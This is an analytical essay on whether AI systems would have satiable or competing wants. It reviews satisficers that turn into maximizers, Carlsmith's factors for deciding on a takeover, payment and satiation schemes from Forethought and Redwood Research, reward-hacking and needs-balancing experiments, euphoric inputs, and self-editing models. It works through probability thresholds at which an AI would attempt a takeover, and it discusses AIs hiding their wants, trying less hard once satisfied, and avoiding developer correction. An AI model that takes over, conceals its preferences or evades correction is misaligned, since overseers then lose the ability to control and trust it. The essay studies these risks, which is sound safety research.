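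The same arithmetic applies to the red car. Suppose each check removes nine-tenths of the AI's remaining doubt, and certainty is worth 1 to the AI. If each check uses resources worth a millionth of that, the AI should stop after six checks. If each uses a billionth, it should stop after nine. If checks are less informative, so that the doubt remaining after n of them is 1/(n + 1), the AI should make about 1,000 checks at a millionth each and about 32,000 at a billionth each. So doubt uses up a lot of resources only when it is hard to reduce.

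Wanting to guard the car forever is more worrying. The defenses the car needs depend on the strength of an attacker the AI may know nothing about, so there is no obvious point at which more defenses stop being worth building. If the AI cares equally about every future year, even a tiny improvement in the car's safety is worth a great deal, because the benefit lasts so long. Wanting to guard the car for only the next ten years would avoid most of this problem.

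### Lazy agents and their servants

If AI systems are dangerous when taking more is easy, making them dislike effort might help, but it would also give them a reason to build something that does the work for them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant, which would spare its maker all future work. In terms of the table, an AI that takes 16 units when it has to do the work itself might take 10,000 when a servant does it.

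The AI also doesn't need to hate work for this to happen. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that does enough and then stops might find building a harder-working mind just as easy as doing the job. It might also remove its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort. They doubt that companies would try to make lazy AI, because customers want their requests carried out thoroughly.

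They predict that even an international project that spent heavily on training an AI not to try too hard would produce only a "surface patch," which would fail by the time developers had pushed the AI far enough to cure cancer. They think the habit of pushing the world toward a goal is simpler and more stable than the habit of pushing it only a little, not too precisely, and without building anything that pushes harder. They describe their points about the lazy person and the sum of wants as simplifications of this deeper reason.

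Given this admission, the arithmetic above can't refute their main belief. But their deeper reason is harder to assess. They attribute it to lessons from past research on the problem without describing any particular result. It is also a prediction about what training will produce, which the example of the lazy person can't establish.

Part of that research concerns satisficers, agents that look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that they are likely to be about as dangerous as maximizers. His satisficer wants the expected number of paperclips to be at least nine, so it is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will, by definition, do at least as well on that measure. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated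 and it can easily rewrite itself, the simplest way to reach its target may be to become a maximizer.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer. A game show contestant wants an average of nine paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss, and if she loses it she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the nine and so average only 8.5 over the two outcomes of the toss, while a maximizer would hold out for ten and average nine. She can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the coin lands.

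Other readers objected that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. His satisficer values any number of paperclips and limits only the average it will settle for. It would therefore be content with a gamble that had a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the average is ten. An agent that saw no value in paperclips beyond the ninth would find the gamble nearly worthless. It also wouldn't care whether it won nine or ten on the game show, so it would have no reason to rewrite itself.

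Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer with a bounded goal, and the dispute ended up being about terminology. The objectors seem to be right about what matters for moderation, because people who are full don't value a tenth sandwich as much as the first. But an agent with a bounded goal can still doubt whether it has met that goal, and Armstrong's post mentions that it might obsessively count the paperclips it already has. It might also build a helper that keeps collecting resources after the agent itself is satisfied.

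One reader asked about an agent that wants enough of several things, which is closer to the human case. Maximizing one of them could easily ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong replied that such an agent can combine its targets into one by tracking whichever is furthest behind, so he thought it would have the same reason to become a maximizer. The reader answered that it would still have to look after every item. With hundreds of items, anything else people value would probably be connected to one of them, so the AI would find it harder to neglect. This argument for many drives is attractive, but it depends on the AI wanting things connected to what people need.

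Armstrong later described an agent that does not directly turn into a maximizer of its original goal (*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, 2017). The agent wants its expected score to stay between a lower and an upper bound, so it has a reason not to become a maximizer, which might overshoot the upper bound. He also says that the design isn't directly useful for anything, and that the agent may sometimes prefer not to receive information.

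A satisficer may also seek power without rewriting itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example with three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the outcomes form one group, and the third is on its own. Averaged across the six possible orders, a satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 ends up in the larger group two-thirds of the time, as often as a maximizer does.

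Power tends to keep more outcomes within reach, so most ways of assigning values to outcomes favor having it, even for an agent that settles for good enough. But this result comes from counting all possible goals equally, and training doesn't choose goals that way. The result is therefore weaker evidence about an AI that a company has deliberately trained toward some goals and away from others.

### When taking more is risky

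In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that an AI's wants may be strange but questions two steps of the sum argument. An AI with strange wants might not have many; for example, it might care only about some alien version of reward. And even if one of its wants made taking over the world attractive, its other wants could outweigh that one.

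To analyze such a choice, Carlsmith uses four factors, which he illustrates with an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system:

- Satisfaction is how happy she is with her best alternative, which is to keep doing her job.
- Ambition is how much she wants the $10 million she could steal, given that she would have to flee abroad and live under a false identity.
- Inhibition is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, such as lying and stealing.
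- Failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid the possible results of a failed attempt, such as prison.

She thinks her chance of success is about 50 percent. Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but a simple way to combine the factors is to say that she will steal if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is the probability of success and the other letters stand for ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument shows at most that A is a little larger than S for an AI with an open-ended want. That is enough to make a takeover worth attempting if p is 1 and I is zero, but not in general.

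How much further the argument goes depends again on whether the want has a ceiling. Suppose that cooperating with people fully satisfies the first want in the earlier example, which is worth 1, and gives the AI nothing toward the second. Suppose also that the AI has no inhibitions and that a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, so F is zero. If the second want has a ceiling of 0.01, a successful takeover is worth 1.01, and the AI should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. An inhibition worth 0.02 would stop it from trying even if it were certain to succeed.

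Without the ceiling, the second want would contribute about 1.15 if a takeover brought the AI 10⁵⁰ units, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. That is more than the first want is worth. The AI would then attempt a takeover that had a 47 percent chance of success, and an inhibition worth 0.02 would make almost no difference. So a want that barely affects ordinary choices can determine a choice when the prize is large enough, even though its returns decline very steeply.

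Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic case for AI risk assumes an AI that could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure. It can also get around its inhibitions by choosing a route that doesn't violate them, so an AI that refused to lie might take over without lying. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over this easily if progress were very fast. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and people could use them to restrict it. He focuses mainly on systems of intermediate ability, which could help make later ones safe, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares focus mainly on what comes after.

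Carlsmith also puts more weight on inhibition than the sum argument does. Wanting the world to be a certain way gives an AI a use for resources, but refusing to do certain things need not. Someone committed to not lying won't lie now, even if their honesty will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. They aren't trying to minimize the number of lies, so they have no use for a galaxy's worth of resources to prevent lying. Carlsmith wants AI systems to follow instructions in the same way, including an instruction to shut down.

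This is a gap in the sum argument, though people will also want AI systems to pursue some ambitious goals. Carlsmith concedes that a system pursuing a goal tends to find holes in whatever restricts it, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to stop AI systems smarter than humans from seeking power.

If ceilings matter so much, developers could try to build them in. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to value wealth w according to

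u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

which has the same shape as the second want with a ceiling. Thornley and MacAskill mostly use an α of 0.01 per dollar. Suppose an AI with that preference thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, and a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. It will choose the promise if the payment is worth about $394, or about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every additional dollar equally would hold out for more than half the universe.

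The figures depend on α, but they leave a lot of room for error. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which a company could still afford for a superintelligence's labor. If α is too large, the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than accept a decent chance of a proper salary.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports some success in training language models toward such preferences. It is harder to know whether the preferences would last in an AI that also cared about some large-scale outcome. An AI that badly wanted to prevent a war, or that expected to have enemies, might find the next billion dollars more useful than the previous billion. Thornley and MacAskill also accept that no payment will work on an AI that is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it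 would be paid.

### Feeding the cheap wants

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risks of misaligned AI, starts with wants that can be fully satisfied and compares them to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person as long as there is food. Almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal to eat probably would. If an AI wants something equally easy to provide, such as a high score for its work, developers who withhold it gain very little and give the AI a reason to turn against them.

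This matters most when a trainer can't monitor behavior or control the reward. For example, hunger makes a dog more obedient while the trainer controls the food and can see the dog, but less obedient if the dog is out of sight or somebody has spilled a bag of food nearby. AI systems that do safety research are often in the second situation, because people have trouble checking the work and the AI may be able to get a high score without doing it properly. Redwood Research hopes that an AI whose desire for a high score was already satisfied would pay more attention to the research.

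The proposal is for developers to offer an AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and to adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. They then provide that payment whenever they don't catch the AI undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. If all its unintended wants are cheap to satisfy, the AI should risk a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. That threshold is about 89 percent for an AI that is 90 percent confident of payment, and about 50 percent for one that is 50 percent confident. The AI's trust in the developers therefore matters at least as much as the size of the payment.

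The essay reports a trial of two attempts with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher showed the model a draft of the proposal and asked how the Stamp Act was relevant to the American Revolution. As a reward, he offered either a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In the first attempt, the model chose the donation but said it didn't think it had cheap preferences of the kind described. In the second, it said the same and chose neither reward. It answered the history question both times.

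The trial is very weak evidence about what the model wants. In the first attempt, the researcher had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the alternative, and two conversations aren't enough to find a point of indifference. The model's denials may have been accurate, or it may have learned that developers disapprove of such wants and so had a reason to hide them. The researcher suspects something like the second, because a summary of the model's reasoning in one attempt included a denial that it secretly wanted a number to go up. That possibility makes such wants much harder to study than human hunger, which people usually admit to.

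Even if developers could identify every easily satisfied want, satisfying them might make an AI more dangerous. Redwood Research describes an AI whose unintended motives are 90 percent easily satisfied and 10 percent ambitious. Once the easily satisfied ones are met, the ambitious ones have little competition for control of what the AI does. The two-want AI shows the same effect, since it spends almost all of a large budget on the weaker want once the stronger one is nearly full. Satiation can therefore remove a drive that was keeping another in check, which is a problem for the objection from human moderation because that objection treats satiation and competing drives as restraints that add up. The easily satisfied wants may still provide some protection, because the AI would lose what developers give it if anyone caught it misbehaving.

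Satisfied AI systems might also try less hard. An AI that has failed a test ten times may keep trying only because it wants the reward, and may give up if it already has the reward. Redwood Research thinks further training could correct this, but worries that the training might also make the AI harder to satisfy. Some reviewers of the draft expected no loss of usefulness, while others expected a loss large enough to make the proposal fail.

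Wants that are easy to satisfy also carry risks if developers ignore them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) points out that anyone, including a criminal or another AI, can offer a high score to an AI that wants one. Such bribes are less tempting if developers already give the AI high scores.

Redwood Research intends the proposal to gain time and useful work from AI systems that can't yet be confident of defeating their developers. It would probably fail with systems vastly more powerful than humanity. Redwood Research explains that this could happen even if none of the AI's wants were ambitious. Because people are unpredictable, an AI that wanted only a high score might eventually find that taking control of the scoring was the most reliable way to get one.

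## Whether training gives AI systems satiation or competing drives

Premise 3 of the objection is that training will give AI systems wants that satiate and compete with one another, much as people's do. Animals get both restraints from having a body. A meal raises an animal's blood sugar, and the animal can't drink or sleep while it eats. A language model has no body, and engineers usually reward it without regard to how much reward it has already had.

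### How engineers compute reward

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In the first, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In the second, it answers questions or carries out tasks, a program gives the results a score, called the reward, and gradient descent makes the behavior that scored well more likely. For a coding task, the reward may be 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. For conversation, it often comes from a second model, the reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer.

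The scoring program usually scores each task separately. The thousandth piece of working code receives the same reward of 1 as the first, because nothing in the model has become sated in the meantime. The reward for each task is capped, since code that passes every test can't score any higher. An AI that came to want exactly what this reward measures would gain nothing from polishing finished code, but it would have no reason to tire of new tasks.

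Yoshida and colleagues point out that homeostatic reward can also make an agent's needs compete. Suppose an agent's drive is the straight-line distance between its state and its set point. If the agent is 3 units short of food and has no other needs, eating 3 units lowers the drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If it is also 4 units short of water, the same meal lowers the drive only from 5 to 4, for a reward of 1, so thirst makes the food less rewarding. This does not happen in a program that scores each task separately.

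A model also may not come to want its reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticizes the common belief that a model will act to maximize whatever it was trained to maximize, on the grounds that errors in training always leave a gap between the two. Because of this gap, a model might have moderate wants even if its reward never runs out, or behave immoderately even if its reward does run out.

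Engineers already use two partial brakes. One is a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. For an answer y, the adjusted reward is

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the earlier version would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model does best under this rule if it gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

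Suppose the earlier version gave a flattering answer 10 percent of the time and a plain one 90 percent of the time, and the reward model scores flattery one point higher. With a β of 1, the best policy flatters 23 percent of the time. With a β of 0.1, it flatters more than 99.9 percent of the time. So the penalty can keep a model close to its old habits, but it doesn't make flattery less rewarding as the model does more of it. If the earlier version already flattered people constantly, the penalty would help preserve that habit.

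There is some evidence that the penalty works. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on training three models, with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, using a bonus for varied answers instead of the penalty. At a learning rate that suits training with the penalty, all three quickly became overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus. Overoptimization means the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers stop improving and then get worse. A lower learning rate helped but didn't fully prevent it.

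*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, including in methods with no separate reward model if they allow enough drift. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal that overeats gets less reward with each mouthful and is eventually punished, whereas an overoptimized language model keeps getting more reward well after its behavior has become harmful.

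The other limit is to train on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. How well this works depends on how engineers combine the scores. Imagine a model with 10 units of effort to divide between objectives A and B. If its reward is the weighted sum 2A + B, it should put all 10 units into A. If the reward is 2√A + √B, it should put 8 into A and 2 into B. Both formulas favor A, but only the second leads to a balance, because it has diminishing returns on each objective.

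### Shard theory and the ice cream example

Alex Turner, who co-wrote the result about power-seeking satisficers, and the AI researcher Quintin Pope think competing drives can arise without anyone designing them. According to their shard theory, people acquire their values through reward during their lifetimes. When a toddler reaches for a glass of juice and enjoys the sweetness, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the drink, such as a tendency to reach for juice when it is nearby. Turner and Pope call the resulting value a shard. Other rewards build other shards, perhaps for a parent's company or for praise, and each is active mainly in situations like the ones that produced it.

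When several shards are active at once, each pushes the person toward some plans over others, and what the person does is roughly a compromise among them. A child who likes juice and also likes her brother may leave him half the glass. If training works on AI in a similar way, a model that has practiced millions of different tasks should have many such values, and wanting reward for its own sake needn't be one of them.

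This gives premise 3 a mechanism, at least for competing drives. It helps less with satiation, because a value that bargains with others can still be insatiable. Bargaining also restrains an AI only where its values conflict. Money and computing power are useful for nearly everything, so an AI's shards might favor different uses for them while all favoring getting more.

Pope also argues that people draw the wrong lesson from the ice cream example. Evolution shaped the human genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and determines which experiences count as rewards, but it had no direct control over what each person learned. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights, which correspond to the connections in a brain. Someone who eats ice cream gets a reward from circuits they were born with, and then wants to eat it again. Pope sees this as normal learning, because people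 generally do more of what they are rewarded for. Evolution couldn't withhold the reward for ice cream because our ancestors never ate any, but AI developers choose the rewards, so they can decline to reward behavior they don't want.

For a related reason, Pope thinks the usual evolutionary comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is. Ancestral and modern humans are different individuals who learned in different surroundings, but the worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently when its surroundings change. Two systems with different training will usually differ more than one system does across two settings.

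In the interview that Pope criticized, Yudkowsky said that optimizing for one thing on the outside produces a different thing on the inside. As a wild guess, he suggested that an AI trained very hard to predict people might come to like tiny pseudo-people that are easier to predict than real ones. Pope replied that predicting text is something a language model does, not something it wants. He noted that human brains also learn to predict what they are about to see, yet hardly anyone sits in a dark room to make that easier. He later conceded that this somewhat overstated the human case, because the brain uses some of its own activity as a source of reward.

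Readers who sided with Yudkowsky made two further replies. The first was that developers choose how to compute rewards but don't choose each reward, so an AI that keeps learning out in the world will get rewards that nobody has checked. The second was that an AI can't learn from its training examples which of two rules to follow if both rules fit every example. This second reply applies Soares's point about early humans to a lifetime of learning instead of to evolution.

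Pope seems right about ice cream, and his account also fits the flattering chatbots, whose training rewarded answers that users liked. But the chatbots show how hard his advice is to follow. Nobody set out to reward dangerous flattery, and developers can withhold a reward only from behavior they recognize as bad. Pope acknowledges part of this difficulty when he notes that the reward often comes from a learned model, and that even its makers don't know exactly how it works.

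His argument also covers only wants that were rewarded directly. Tinbergen's oystercatcher had presumably never been rewarded for brooding enormous eggs. Something that never appeared in training might similarly trigger an AI's learned responses more strongly than anything that did.

### A reward with a cap and a way to cheat

Developers could try to build in satiation by rewarding an AI for satisfying needs that can be fully met. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when the agent can also meet those needs without doing its job.

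In a small grid world called DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for success was nearly 1, and slightly less the longer the agent took. Metoyer added three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need could range from 0 (fully met) to 1, started every attempt at 0.5 and grew a little with each step. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent's extra reward was the amount by which the drive fell.

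As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, these rewards can't add up to more than the initial drive, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 in total from meeting its needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that instantly reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of an attempt gives the full reward of 0.75, and using it again adds very little. The sensible plan is to use it once or twice and then fetch the key. On the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent following this plan always received at least 1.46. An agent that never reached the goal could receive at most 0.75.

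The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Across four combinations of settings, they solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 runs with it. In a second task, fetching a ball from a locked room, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 runs with it. The table shows the results for one combination of settings in DoorKey.

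| What the agent could earn or do | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset action | 20 of 20 |
| Free reset action | 1 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| Reset costs 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |
| Reset costs 1 per press | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped a great deal as long as the agent had to meet them by working toward the goal. When it could reset them without penalty, it did worse than an agent with no needs. A penalty of 0.1 per press, about a tenth of the task's reward, was enough to restore the agent's performance on the task in all 20 runs. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 would succeed.

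The failed agents wandered almost at random, rather than pressing the reset compulsively like the rats that Routtenberg and Lindy let starve. Depending on the settings, they pressed the reset on between 6 and 27 percent of steps, while chance would give 14 percent. They picked up the key in most attempts but seldom opened the door. Their needs stayed low, and they collected 93 to 96 percent of the reward available for meeting them.

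Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that an agent acting at random already presses the reset about 91 times in a full attempt. It therefore gets almost all the reward the needs can give before it has learned anything, and these steady small rewards mask the rare one for reaching the goal. The training records are consistent with this. Nearly every agent reached the goal at some point, but of the 77 that did so and later failed, only 7 had first partly learned the route, and the other 70 never learned it.

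The fault was therefore in the learner rather than the objective. Keramati and Gutkin's proof concerns an agent that maximizes its reward perfectly, and such an agent would have solved the task in Metoyer's grid world. A cap on reward removes the incentive to abandon the job, but an actual learner may abandon it anyway, so choosing a moderate reward may not be enough to produce moderate AI. This result only weakly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the agents were useless rather than excessive, and a more capable learner would presumably have found the better plan.

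Another of Metoyer's results looks more like excess. Some agents picked up and dropped the key over and over when they had no reset action and their needs grew quickly. They did this in 18 of 20 runs when the needs grew by a thirtieth of their range at each step, and in none of 20 when the needs grew by a 160th. At a still faster rate, agents that did this kept the need for picking things up fairly low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, even though the reward treated all three equally. Their total reward from the needs was negative. The effect disappeared under a different training setting, and it didn't last in the second task.

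Metoyer tested one algorithm in two tiny worlds, barely varied its configuration, and made the reset available at every step. He says that nothing in his data bears directly on language models. But he wrote down his predictions before each round and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed, which makes it less likely that he picked only the striking results.

### Language models with needs to balance

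Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep things in balance when someone explains the needs to them. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, a model saw the current state, its past actions and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers. Each run lasted 100 steps, and each model did ten runs of four tasks:

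- Harvest a resource that grows back faster when more of it is left.
- Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes.
- Keep two independent quantities near their targets.
- Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns and with a penalty for letting the totals drift apart.

Both models did well with one quantity, topping it up when it was low and waiting when it was high. With two quantities, they often began well, but in some runs they later pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount with only brief interruptions until it was adding 325. The quantity finished 10,978 units above its target of 100. By then, the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 per step, while the reward for adding 325 units was 325. The model kept the first quantity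 close to its target throughout.

In the task with diminishing returns, both models tended to drop one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units sensibly at first, but from step 11 it gave all 10 to the first goal at every step shown in the published record. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. At that point, one more unit would have been worth about seven times as much to the neglected goal. A hint in the instructions to balance the goals improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini had abandoned the first goal entirely by step 6.

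In the harvesting task, the models made milder mistakes in opposite directions. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the resource to recover properly. GPT-4o mini let the resource grow to its maximum and then harvested less than it could have, cycling through the amounts 2, 3 and 4.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble those of a runaway optimizer, but they have not established the cause. One of their hypotheses is that models fall back on the assumption that more is better. Another is that training on a plain sum of several scores, such as 2A + B, has taught models to favor one objective over the rest, so they suggest training on scores with diminishing returns instead. A third is that a model increasingly copies its own recent answers and pays less attention to the instructions.

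Copying seems the most likely explanation for the worst case. Amounts that climb by five each time look more like a model continuing a number sequence than like an appetite, and the cycle of 2, 3 and 4 in the harvesting task shows no appetite at all. But copying alone doesn't explain why the models managed one quantity so much better than two.

These results are poor evidence that language models have insatiable wants. The quantities were items in a game, not the models' own needs, and the models had to answer with bare numbers, without working through the problem first. Some runs went well throughout, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, so the published examples may make failure look more common than it was. Newer and larger models may do much better. But the experiment shows that a model can understand a set point, respect it for 40 steps and then ignore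 it, whereas an animal's hunger doesn't depend on remembering the rules.

### Inputs optimized to please a model

A more direct test is to look for a superstimulus that works on a language model. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Richard Ren and colleagues tried to make some. They study "functional wellbeing", which means that a model behaves as if some experiences were good for it and others bad, whether or not it is conscious. They asked models to choose between pairs of experiences, then optimized new inputs, which they call euphorics, to win as many of these comparisons as possible.

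Some euphorics are text, such as one written for the model Qwen 2.5 72B that describes sunlight through leaves, just-baked bread, good friends and a loved one's hand. Others are images that the researchers adjusted by gradient descent. These look like noise to people, but models shown them described kittens, baby pandas and smiley faces. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models also preferred inputs about cozy afternoons to curing cancer.

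Fortune (2026) reports that a euphoric image also makes a model less likely to end a conversation when given the option. Ren told the magazine that the image seems to make the model "very euphoric and very happy."

The images are superstimuli in Tinbergen's sense, and they are awkward for Pope's argument. Presumably no developer rewarded a model for choosing an image of colored noise. The preference came from what the model had learned about ordinary images and text, and a search then found something that triggered it far more strongly. The text euphorics are more reassuring. A person asked to imagine a perfect afternoon might well describe the same bread and sunlight, as one would expect if models pick up their preferences largely from human writing.

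But it isn't clear that a euphoric satisfies a want. Researchers have long been able to alter an image slightly so that a model mistakes a panda for a gibbon, and this error isn't evidence that the model wanted to see a gibbon. An optimized input might similarly make a model choose it without satisfying any want. The euphorics were optimized only for choices between pairs, yet they also made models report greater happiness and write in a more cheerful tone. That makes this explanation less likely, though all of these measures could depend on the same internal feature, which the optimized inputs might exploit.

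These results also don't show whether a model's preference for a euphoric weakens with repeated exposure, as diners' appetite for potatoes does when they keep eating them. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same euphoric a hundred times and then measuring what it would give up for one more.

A preference this strong for an input might also have little effect on a model's behavior. The Center reports that euphorics don't reduce a model's capabilities, whereas the rats with electrodes stopped eating. A model that picks the pleasant text over a human life in a hypothetical comparison may never try to obtain such a text while fixing someone's code. Superstimuli are dangerous mostly to creatures that seek them out, and the studies so far mainly cover what models choose when a researcher offers them the choice.

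### Training a model to stop

Even if training doesn't produce satiation, developers might be able to teach a model to do what people ask and no more. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that passivity makes a model less useful, because difficult work such as developing medical cures requires initiative. Some past models were a little lazy, and the companies retrained them to try harder.

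Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that companies can't reliably give an AI any particular temperament. Their examples are xAI's Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and Google's Gemini, which drew racially diverse Nazis, probably because of an instruction to portray diversity. These examples show what clumsy instructions can do, but they are weaker evidence about training, which changes the model itself. The point about usefulness is harder to answer, because customers pay for persistence that is closely related to the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

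*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides some evidence that models differ consistently in how readily they stop. Stroganov gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. A model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopt it or declare that it had finished. In one version of the experiment he told the models to make themselves happier, in another he told them to make themselves better, and in a third he set no goal. Each model did three runs of each version, normally with a limit of 20 rounds.

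Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, including those where the goal was their own happiness. Opus usually stopped within three rounds. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only one of nine runs. Stroganov manually extended one of GPT-4o's self-improvement runs, which reached 101 rounds with the model still adding items such as "crisis de-escalation frameworks." Grok-4 stopped when its goal was happiness or when it had no goal, but not when its goal was self-improvement.

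Overall, the choice of model mattered more than what Stroganov asked it to do. This is some evidence that developers can give a model a temperament, since something in how Anthropic made its two models apparently left both with a habit of stopping. It doesn't show that Anthropic intended the habit, or that it would survive in a model with more to gain from continuing. Rewriting a prompt brings no money or computing power, and the models had little reason to expect a twentieth draft to be better than the third. Stroganov also ran each combination only three times, and the companies' hidden instructions may explain some of the differences.

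When Claude Opus 4.5 stopped, it explained that making further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest." This judgment about its own conduct is closer to a person deciding that a craving isn't worth acting on than to satiation, since the model didn't report that it had become happy enough.

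## Whether an AI's reflection would restrain it

When Claude Opus 4.5 declined to keep rewriting its prompt, it judged the next edit by standards it already had. Yudkowsky and Soares think any mind that reflects will do the same, so they expect reflection to do little to restrain an AI. A person might decide to eat less sugar because they also want to stay healthy. An AI would likewise have only its other wants to judge a want by, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect those to be just as strange.

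### Goals that endorse themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a sufficiently capable AI will be able to change itself. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the companion site, they grant that today's systems can't, because those systems understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. A later system might learn to edit its weights, or design a successor that is easier to understand. It would have a reason to try, because an AI can probably get more of whatever it wants by becoming smarter.

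The next premise is that the AI will choose these changes using the preferences it has at the time. An essay on If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. Suppose it also keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments. It will want to correct the predictions, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal. But when it examines its desire for giant cheesecakes, it will endorse the desire, because the desire leads to the giant cheesecakes it wants. People endorse their love for their families for the same reason, and few of them feel trapped by it.

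The example seems odd partly because people imagine that they would get bored. But boredom, like getting tired of eating potatoes, is part of human motivation, and a mind without boredom would not develop it just by thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that an AI's preferences about its own preferences will be alien. They accept that many people become kinder as they grow wiser, but a serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined probably becomes more dangerous. A person torn between spite and harmony may choose harmony because of other things they care about. An AI might be torn between whatever makes it inflame a user's psychosis and whatever makes it invent facts, and it would settle the conflict using other drives that nobody chose.

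Reflection could remove traits that people would want an AI to keep. Curiosity, for example, is a rough guide to which information is worth having, and people have grown fond of their own. An AI that was curious but didn't value its curiosity might correctly conclude that it could calculate the value of information directly, and delete the trait. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could undo its engineers' early progress toward humane goals in an afternoon.

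Reflection could also weaken an AI's restraint. A habit of stopping after three drafts is a blunt impulse that substitutes for calculating whether another draft is worthwhile. People who take semaglutide strengthen their satiation because they want to be thinner, and an AI with a use for more resources might have an equally good reason to weaken its own.

### Values that protect themselves

A mind almost certainly judges its values by those same values. This implies that reflection will tend to preserve whatever an AI already cares about, but not that reflection will fail to restrain it. An honest AI that considered becoming dishonest, for example, would object because it would foresee that the change would lead to lies. The argument's pessimism therefore comes from the premise that an AI's values will be alien by the time it can edit them, which the cheesecake example assumes but does not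 support.

Steven Byrnes gives an everyday example of such protection in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He knows that smoking might change what he wants. An AI that understood its own training could avoid a superstimulus for the same reason, but it could also avoid any situation in which its developers would correct a bad desire.

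Byrnes also imagines a man in the middle of a years-long project to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because the project depends on his continuing to care about it. Byrnes expects most desires about the distant future to be self-protecting in this way, regardless of their content. He calls this a very strong default but not a certainty, because an agent may have other desires that lead it to welcome change, just as people are often glad that their wants have changed over the decades.

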